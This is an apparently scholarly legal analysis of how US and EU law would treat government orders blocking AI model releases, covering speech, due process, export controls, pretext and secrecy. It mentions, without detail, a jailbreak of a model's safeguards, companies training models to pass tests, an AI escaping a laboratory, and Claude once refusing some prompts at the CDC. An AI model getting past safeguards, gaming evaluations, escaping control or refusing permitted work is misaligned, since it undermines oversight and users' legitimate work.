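The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. The Secretary's order is certainly a restraint in advance, but it is harder to say whether it restrains speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software.

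Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was speech because cryptographers read such code to learn one another's ideas. It struck down the government's licensing rules as a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. But *Bernstein* does not bind any court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

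Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged federal licensing rules that kept him from posting encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it said judges should also consider what the code does when run. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

Neither case settled whether the First Amendment protects software that people run but do not read. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it, but the panel expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle did not involve any. Their argument does not need the precedent, since hardly anyone reads billions of numbers to learn another person's views.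 A scientist who publishes weights so that others can study how a model works would have a better claim to be communicating something.

A model's output raises a different speech question from its weights. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, because the Supreme Court extended those rights to corporations as associations of people. But a person who uses a model to write an essay is still speaking, and the First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail. Customers could therefore object that the order deprives them of something they want to read, even if the weights are not speech.

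### A licence to publish

If the order restricts speech, the government would have to justify both its procedure and its purpose. The leading case on procedure, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a Baltimore cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to go to court and prove his case, with no assurance of a quick decision.

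Mark and Scher draw four requirements for a licensing law from *Freedman* and related cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, the applicant's right to go to court, and a burden on the government to prove that a refusal is justified. The Secretary's letter in the example sets no standard or deadline, and it leaves the company to prove that its model is safe. Congress could write a better law, but speed would be the hardest requirement to meet, since the Court in *Freedman* mentioned with approval a New York procedure in which a trial followed within a day and a ruling within two more. Judges would probably allow longer for an AI model, because testing one may take weeks, while watching a film takes two hours.

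These safeguards are unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what anyone says, as a limit on noise in a park does. A ban on models that give instructions for making pathogens is harder to classify. Mark and Scher prefer to treat it as a restriction on dangerous conduct, unlike the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's avoidance of the Tiananmen Square protests. But testers would judge a model by reading its answers, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for the ban to be treated as content-based.

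On that view, a judge would apply strict scrutiny. The order would have to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored, so it should not restrict much more speech than the danger requires. Preventing a man-made epidemic is surely a compelling interest. The Secretary would probably struggle to show that the order is narrowly tailored, because he banned the online version as well as the weights, and filters might make the online version safe enough.

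Mark and Scher find support for a well-drafted law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court let Congress forbid this without proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. The comparison is useful but limited, because that law covered help coordinated with named groups and left people free to speak independently, and a company that publishes model weights for everyone is not coordinating with anybody.

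If a court found the rule content-neutral, the government would need to show only that the rule was closely connected to an important interest. It has often met that standard with software. For example, judges have declined to block restrictions on computer files for 3D-printed guns when challengers raised free-speech claims. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used this milder standard to uphold a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. However, Congress had passed that law by large majorities, while the Secretary in the example acted alone.

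### Keeping research secret

A government worried about AI might also want to stop scientists from publishing the methods behind it. Mark and Scher suggest copying the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about the manufacture and use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone at a university or private company. No official has to classify the information first. Congress would need to pass a new law to treat AI research the same way.

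A law that let the government block publication of a research paper would face a much harder test than licensing, because a paper is plainly speech and the government would be forbidding it outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and courts have since treated his phrase as a test.

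The government has rarely met Justice Stewart's standard for barring publication. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Officials could also point to a weapon the United States had already tested. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not shown comparable destructive power, and recommended classifying only research that posed a threat of the kind Stewart described.

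Secrecy would also be hard to enforce, because a programmer may need only rented computers to use a new training method, whereas building a bomb from a design requires uranium or plutonium.

### Notice, reasons and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. That usually means giving the affected person notice, a chance to respond, and a decision by an impartial official. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest and the risk of a mistake, including how much extra procedure would reduce that risk, against the burden on the government.

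Judges do not put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $200 million, and a three-day hearing would cut the chance of one from 30 percent to 10 percent. The hearing would prevent $40 million in expected losses. If three more days of access carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss from waiting is $10 million, so the hearing should come first. At a 1 in 100 chance, that loss rises to $100 million, so officials should act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

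In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. But in 1908 it had let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold store and hear the owner's objections later. Mark and Scher infer that courts would let officials withdraw an AI licence without a hearing in an emergency, since uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than bad food. They are probably right when the emergency is obvious. But when the company denies that any danger exists, the size of the alleged disaster cannot justify skipping a hearing that might show the company is right.

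To be entitled to a hearing, a company must also have something to lose. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a person needs a legitimate claim to a benefit, not just a hope of getting it. Developers currently need no permission to release a model, so a refusal by the Secretary would take away a freedom they already have. Under a licensing law, a first-time applicant might have only a hope of getting a licence. Mark and Scher advise Congress to say exactly when a company's claim begins and to make licences expire. This would spare the government some hearings, but it would also give companies a reason to please officials as each renewal approached.

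A recent case shows that national security does not remove the right to a hearing. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a chance to respond beforehand, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse denying it. She also found that officials had exceeded their statutory authority and punished the company for criticising them. Whitford (2026) noted in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that appeals were possible. The dispute concerned government contracts, not the release of a model, but an order that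 takes a product away from every customer threatens a company at least as much.

A company could also claim unequal treatment if a rival sold an equally capable model without interference. Mark and Scher expect such claims to fail unless the company shows that the government had no rational basis for singling it out. They advise regulators to record each company's safety failures so that the regulators can explain any difference in treatment.

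### Rules without public comment

Agencies must also follow fair procedure when they make general rules, such as a list of tests every model must pass. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone and responds to them. White House officials also review important rules before and after the comment period.

Mark and Scher think this is too slow for AI. By their figures, the first White House review can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and the final review 90 more, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A complicated rule may stay open for comment for 180 days, which raises the total to 360. An agency that sends the same questions to ten or more companies needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say that approval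 can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 if the last White House review takes its full 60.

They therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing and research classification from all three requirements. The law already lets an agency skip public comment on military or foreign-affairs matters, or when it has "good cause" because waiting would be impracticable or against the public interest. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted this justification for aviation-security rules issued more than a year after the September 11 attacks. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and in 2022 a judge struck down a federal mask mandate on public transport partly because officials had misused the exception. A clear exemption from Congress would protect an AI agency from a similar defeat.

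The delay is a serious problem because a model could pass year-old tests for a dangerous ability and still be dangerous. But a blanket exemption from public comment would make the process much less open. During the comment period, an outside scientist can point out that a test measures the wrong thing, or a small company can show that only its largest rivals could afford to comply. Without the public record this produces, people might learn what "safe" meant only after the agency had refused a model, and a judge would find it harder to tell whether the agency had ignored an obvious objection.

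The exemption would also be hard to reconcile with Mark and Scher's own advice that licensing standards must be clear and well supported. Congress could instead exempt only the technical tests, so that the agency could update them at once, and still require comments on the basic rules, such as who needs a licence and how to appeal. The agency could publish each new test, take comments afterwards and let the test lapse after six months unless it had answered them. It would have to keep a few test questions secret so that companies could not train their models to pass, but it could still explain what the questions measured.

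### Judging the evidence

If the judge finds no problem with the agency's authority, free speech or procedure, she turns to the evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The Supreme Court has said that an agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge cannot overturn the order just because she would have decided differently.

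Judges are most reluctant to interfere with technical predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, though nobody could be sure because no permanent storage site existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption and wrote that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It did not want judges to choose between experts on a question the experts could not settle.

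A forecast that a model will help someone make a pathogen is much the same kind of prediction. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had held lengthy proceedings, acknowledged the uncertainties and explained why it thought they did not matter. The Secretary in the example attached no analysis, so there is little for a judge to defer to. Courts also assess a decision by the reasons officials gave when they made it, so government lawyers cannot supply better ones later. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin found the designation arbitrary. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged.

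Courts give officials even more latitude on national security, and Judge Lin herself accepted that the government deserves deference on such questions. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court relied on the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data. But officials must still show that they made a judgment to which a court can defer.

### What export law takes away

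Most of the ordinary rules do not apply to export-control decisions. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control statute in the U.S. Code, exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment, hearings and licences, and from its chapter on judicial review.

The exemption is older than the 2018 statute. *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, called the same exemption in an earlier export law unnecessary. It urged Congress to repeal the exemption and to design court review that would burden foreign policy and national security as little as possible. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

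A company could still sue over free speech or due process, because the Supreme Court presumes that Congress does not mean to block constitutional claims unless it says so clearly. The company could also argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the export statute did not allow blacklisting for human-rights abuses, but the court said it would intervene only if the department had patently exceeded its authority.

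| Objection to the order | Ordinary agency order | Export-control order |
|---|---|---|
| The statute does not allow it | Judge reads the statute independently | Succeeds only if the violation is obvious |
| The agency skipped public comment | Available, with exceptions | Not available |
| The decision was arbitrary | Available | Not available |
| It violates free speech | Available | Available |
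| It denied due process | Available | Available |

In a dispute over whether using a chatbot counts as an export, the Commerce Department could perhaps win with a merely arguable reading of the statute. *Loper Bright* would ordinarily require the judge to find the best reading, but the Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review, which does not apply here. A judge might still apply the major questions doctrine, which does not depend on the Act.

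One lawsuit could have tested these points. Legion, a legal software company, sued on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5, which its Canadian developers had been using (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model on someone else's servers (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts generally dismiss a case when nothing remains for them to fix, so an official who lifts an order quickly enough may never have to defend it in court.

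### The European Union's approach

If the European Commission used its new powers to demand the model's withdrawal in Europe, the company could ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision, and could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The company can challenge only an act with legal effects. The AI Act calls the demand a "request", but it would probably qualify because it is backed by a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover.

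The company's main argument would be proportionality, a general principle of EU law. The Commission's measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work, and its harm must not be out of proportion to its benefit. Withdrawing a model that can write instructions for a pathogen is clearly suitable, but it is necessary only if better filters or identity checks would not be enough. An American court reviewing an ordinary agency order for arbitrariness would not normally require the least burdensome effective option, although a court applying strict scrutiny would come close to requiring it.

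EU judges also defer to technical assessments. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The drug company Pfizer had challenged the ban because scientists had not proved that this use of the antibiotic made human infections harder to treat. The court let the EU act before the danger was certain, but it required a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed and ruled out bans based on purely hypothetical risks. That would be a sensible standard for AI models, because governments would need evidence of danger but not proof.

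The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone facing an adverse decision the right to respond before it is made, to see their file and to receive reasons. These rights still apply in security cases. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled a freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him. But the rights allow for confidentiality, and the Commission can act before hearing from the person affected when a warning would defeat the purpose.

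On paper, then, an EU company has better protection than an American one facing an export letter. But it may still win too late, because the Commission's decision stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, and cases in the General Court often take well over a year.

### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to limit their own power to restrict developers and users. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

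This test is much stricter than the usual constitutional test for business regulation, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Montana's Act in effect gives data centres and software a level of protection that courts usually reserve for speech and other fundamental rights. A Montana agency would probably lose in court if it blocked a model because it might put accountants out of work. It would have a compelling interest in blocking a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen, but it would still have to show why a narrower restriction would not work.

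The Act still permits some restrictions. Its examples of compelling interests include protecting people from deepfakes and fraud, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It also requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk-management policy.

Montana's Act would not help the company in the example, because the order came from the federal government and the Act binds only Montana's state and local governments. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state cannot tell federal officials how to use powers that Congress has given them. If the Commerce Secretary had no valid federal authority for the order, the company would win without the Act. A later legislature could also repeal the Act.

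## How can a safety reason be told from a pretext?

A company that sues over a refusal may believe that the danger officials cited was a pretext, meaning that it was not the real reason for their decision. Anthropic had grounds to suspect this in June 2026, when it was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate penalty. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his building. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter, and Hegseth's reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's reasons.

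### Why motive is hard to prove

A real risk and an improper motive can coexist. Suppose a health inspector finds rats in the kitchen of a restaurant whose owner he dislikes. He is right to close it, even though he enjoys doing so. The owner has a good complaint only if the inspector would have let a friend's restaurant with the same problem stay open.

American judges ask a similar question when someone claims that officials punished him for speaking. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained the rule in her August ruling for Anthropic. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the officials' action, the officials must prove that they would have acted the same way without it, not just that they could have. Since nobody can observe what officials would have done if the company hadn't spoken, both sides have to argue from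 memos, dates and how officials treated other companies.

Officials write most of those memos and choose when to release them. The Pentagon's formal determination against Anthropic was dated 3 March, but the company did not receive it until 19 March, after it had sued, according to a court filing by Anthropic (2026). Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the file the agency compiles, and they let a challenger search further only after a strong showing that the agency acted in bad faith. The challenger may need the undisclosed documents to make that showing.

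Several people also usually shape a decision, so there may be no single real reason behind it. An analyst may fear an attack, her superior may want to please the White House, and the Secretary who signs the order may have thought little about either.

### Plan B

The FDA approved Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill, for prescription use in 1999. In 2003 its maker asked to sell it without a prescription. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour and its own reviewers agreed, but in May 2004 a senior official refused, citing a lack of evidence about girls under 16. The maker then offered to keep the prescription rule for younger girls. The agency delayed its decision, and in 2006 it allowed sales without a prescription only to adults.

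Annie Tummino, a women's health campaigner, and others sued, and the federal court in Brooklyn let their lawyers question FDA officials under oath. In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman found that the agency had acted in bad faith and under political pressure. Senior managers had been unusually involved, and witnesses testified that they had decided to refuse before the scientific reviews were finished. The agency had also abandoned its usual practice of applying findings about older teenagers to younger ones. Korman ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription and to reconsider the remaining restrictions.

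In 2011 the FDA was ready to remove the age limit, but President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. In 2013 Korman called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions. The first refusals came under President Bush, so administrations of both parties used a safety regulator in this way.

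The proof in this case was unusually good because the agency's own scientists had put their disagreement in writing. Even so, the lawsuit lasted more than eight years, and an AI model would have been obsolete long before it ended.

### The census question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would include a citizenship question. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since his first weeks in office, and that his staff had gone from department to department looking for one that would request it.

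In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the power to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and enough evidence to make the choice reasonable. But five justices held that his explanation did not match what he had done. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Ross's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the matter back to the department. The administration soon dropped the question because it had to print the forms.

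The Court never said what Ross's real reason was, so a challenger can win by showing that the stated reason is false without proving what the real one was. But Roberts wrote that judges may not reject a decision merely because officials also had unstated reasons or were influenced by politics. The rule also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company that received another export letter like the one of June 2026 would probably have to rely on the Constitution instead.

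### California's nuclear moratorium

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Utilities challenged the law because Congress had reserved nuclear safety to federal authorities. States still controlled economic questions, such as whether a plant was needed and what it would cost.

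California said its moratorium on new nuclear plants had an economic purpose, since a plant with nowhere to put its waste might have to shut down and leave customers to cover the cost. The utilities had reason to doubt this, because legislators had passed the law days before a public vote on a stricter nuclear safety measure. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a moratorium based on safety would be unlawful. But it accepted the economic purpose and declined to look for the true motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also thought the search pointless, because California could have stopped new plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway.

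### What a label is worth

In the California case, the law would have been struck down if the state had justified it on safety grounds, so the state had every reason to give another justification. American officials who want to stop an AI model have the opposite incentive, because citing national security gives them export powers and sympathetic judges, which citing a worry about jobs would not. The stated reason often shows which power an official wants to use, but it is poor evidence of what worries him. A formal rule does not settle the matter either, since China's chatbot criteria list subversion alongside terrorism.

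The courts in the Plan B and census cases could look past the stated reason because one official or a small group had made the decision and left records of it. A legislature's motives are much harder to examine, so a moratorium that Congress passed would be fairly safe from a charge of pretext, even if many members voted for it because they disliked technology companies. This protection is defensible, since a law that binds a whole industry is a clumsy way to punish one firm, but it means judges will not catch a legislature that uses a false reason.

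### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The supply-chain dispute began over a contract in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for either.

Judge Lin's order describes what followed. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company to accept his terms within three days. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President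 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

In the Pentagon's written analysis of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very close". Anthropic showed that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government dropped its claim that it did.

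Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. One of her reasons was that the punishment went well beyond the stated danger. A worry about sabotage in weapons systems could not explain a ban at agencies with no security role, or a boycott by contractors whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. The law also required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but Lin found only boilerplate statements that none were available.

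The government's case is better than that summary suggests. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from another supplier, but the Pentagon said this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products.

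Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The statute Lin considered concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The second statute covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

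The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The courts interpreted the same incidents differently, too. Claude had once refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Steptoe reports that the appeals court treated such episodes as reasonable grounds for concern. Lin stressed that Anthropic had promptly fixed the first problem and told the Pentagon it did not object to the operation.

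The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered the president's post and the contractor boycott, the broadest and most hostile measures. The appeals court reviewed a narrower order about the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as caution. Still, the judges had much the same facts and reached opposite conclusions about motive, so an outsider should not be very confident in either.

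Both rulings stood in late November. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, while the other remains in force for Pentagon contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

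### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions that an outsider can ask about a refusal without reading anyone's mind.

| Test | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials gather the evidence before they decided? | The analysis is dated after the decision | Michael wrote his memo three days after Hegseth announced the designation |
| Do they treat similar models alike? | A new standard appears for one product | The FDA abandoned its usual practice for Plan B |
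| Does the restriction fit the risk? | It covers people who pose no such danger | Hegseth's boycott covered business unrelated to the military |
| Could the developer cure the fault? | The company fixes the problem and the refusal continues | Plan B's maker accepted an age limit, and the FDA delayed again |
| Does the government apply the same standard to its own use? | Officials keep using what they call dangerous | Agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon called the company a risk |

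Failing a test makes pretext more likely but does not prove it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an order is pretextual, and that a pretextual order is three times as likely as an honest one to fail a given test. If the order fails, the odds of pretext rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. Someone who began at 60 percent would now be at about 82 percent, so the two may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The Center for American Progress starts from a high probability because it thinks the administration's record of targeting opponents leaves little reason to trust the administration.

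Several failures together are weaker evidence of pretext if they share an innocent cause. For example, an official with only one evening to prepare an order may gather little evidence and also write the order too broadly.

Passing the tests does not prove honesty either, because officials who know the tests can date a memo correctly or briefly restrict a friendly company for appearances. Both tactics have drawbacks, though, since a false file requires several people to keep quiet and the restriction annoys the company.

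### The June directive under the tests

Officials had some evidence before the letter of 12 June. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government could fairly say that it acted on a warning from a partner both sides trusted. This distinguishes the directive from the census case, where the department went looking for a reason. But the controls did not go through interagency review, and the joint analysis that Lutnick cited came afterwards. The public does not know whether any government expert reproduced Amazon's result or wrote an assessment of it before Lutnick signed, though a single dated document could settle that.

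On equal treatment, Anthropic says that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials could reject the comparison, because they feared that the bypass gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, which GPT-5.5 may not have had. When OpenAI had a model of that class ready two weeks later, the government held it back too.

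That is a good answer, although OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties. An earlier refusal by Anthropic, which Sacks alleged and the company has not confirmed, would explain the difference. It would also help to know whether officials tried similar bypasses on other companies' models, because a safety standard should be tested on more than one company.

The directive fits its stated risk least well. A limit based on nationality is a poor response to a jailbreak, and Lutnick also applied it to Mythos 5, although the jailbreak was in Fable 5. The government's reported concern about foreign military intelligence explains the directive better. Spies can hide their nationality and location, so a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone might have kept out only those who were honest about them. A model with fewer safeguards would also be more valuable to spies.

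Even so, that concern does not explain why Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify and supervise, lost access for two weeks. On 26 June, officials exempted those working on Mythos 5. They may not have had time to write such an exemption on the first evening, but they had time the following week. One anonymous source alleged that a hostile group had already got into Mythos. Evidence of that might justify the wider ban, but nobody has published any.

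The government probably does best on the fourth test. Anthropic built a new filter, the department examined it, and the controls ended after 18 days. An official who mainly wanted to hurt the company could have kept them in place much longer. But the letter apparently contained no standard for an adequate fix, and Anthropic announced its commitments on the day the controls ended. An official who wanted influence over the company's future releases would also have lifted the controls after getting it. The full terms of the settlement would help distinguish these explanations.

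Government agencies regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5, but this is less suspicious than it first appears. Officials can reply that export law concerns foreigners, and that an agency defending its network is unlikely to trick a model into helping with an attack. When the danger is misuse, it is reasonable to consider who the user is. The reply would fail if the danger were that a model might act on its own, because such a model could escape from a government laboratory as easily as from a company. It is not known whether agencies kept any access between 12 and 26 June, or whether they barred their own foreign contractors as strictly as Anthropic had to bar its staff.

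On the public facts, the June directive looks much less like a pretext than the measures of February and March. It is equally consistent with officials who were honestly alarmed and in a hurry and with officials who were alarmed but would have been more patient with a company they liked. The missing documents might not show which is true. The clearest evidence would be how officials treat a rival whose model has the same flaw and whose executives also said no.

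### Thin but serious warnings

Strict tests could make officials too timid. Suppose a single source tells an intelligence agency that a group has found a way to get working pathogen instructions from a model. Officials think the claim has a 5 percent chance of being true and estimate that the resulting attack would cost $50 billion, so the expected loss is $2.5 billion. If shutting the model down for a week would cost the public $100 million and prevent the attack, they should do it, even though the warning is probably false.

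If officials follow that rule honestly, 19 out of 20 such shutdowns will turn out to be false alarms. Critics will then say that the danger was invented, and an official who remembers the last hearing in Congress may ignore the next warning. Justice Clarence Thomas raised a related worry in the census case when he dissented from the finding of pretext. He warned that opponents of any executive decision would now have an incentive to construct stories about bad motives.

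This is a good argument against judging a refusal by whether the danger proved real. It is weaker against the five tests, which mostly concern what officials did with the evidence they had. The official in the example can be unsure of the warning and still pass the first test by writing half a page before he acts, naming the kind of source and admitting that it may be wrong. He can also treat other models alike by asking whether the warning applies to them, and make a cure possible by saying that the order will end if tests fail to reproduce the bypass.

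A vague warning makes it harder to fit an order to the danger, because an official can't tell which users are dangerous. He may have to restrict everyone for a few days, but he will learn more each day, so a broad order becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. It would be unreasonable to cancel the order on its first night because the file supporting it was only half a page long, but reasonable to cancel it if nothing had been added to the file three weeks later.

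The tests will still deter some officials from refusing deployment. A cautious official may worry that a frank note about a 5 percent chance of an attack will embarrass him, and wait for better evidence while the attack goes ahead. Requiring proof would increase that danger, and so would treating one failed test as proof of bad faith. But if officials never have to answer the tests, a few refusals that look like favours or punishments will lead companies and judges to start doubting every warning, including a correct one based on a single source.

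## What happens when a refusal is kept secret?

An official who shuts down a model because of one source's warning may need to protect that source for years. He has less reason to hide the rule he applied, and even less to hide that he acted. A government that refuses deployment can keep four different things secret, and each secret makes a different kind of accountability difficult.

| What officials hide | What becomes difficult | Example |
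|---|---|---|
| The standard | Preparing to meet it, and checking that officials treat companies alike | The White House review framework |
| The order | Suing, protesting or voting over a decision | Invention secrecy orders, the EU's halt on new crops |
| The evidence | Testing whether the danger is real | The hydrogen bomb case of 1979 |
| The state's own use | Noticing that the government has kept a power it denies to others | Officials' access to models under review |

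### A hidden standard

In early August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework for reviewing new AI models was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part would see the text. The June executive order had made the cyber tests classified, but it did not require officials to publish or withhold the rest.

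Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), published on the group's website. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the official list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The article, dated 6 November, mentions no court ruling on the refusal.

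The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials withheld it, citing national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations. The last ground looks weak, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that the exemption for deliberations does not cover rules an agency has adopted. But the government needs only one valid ground, and judges rarely second-guess a claim that a document is properly classified.

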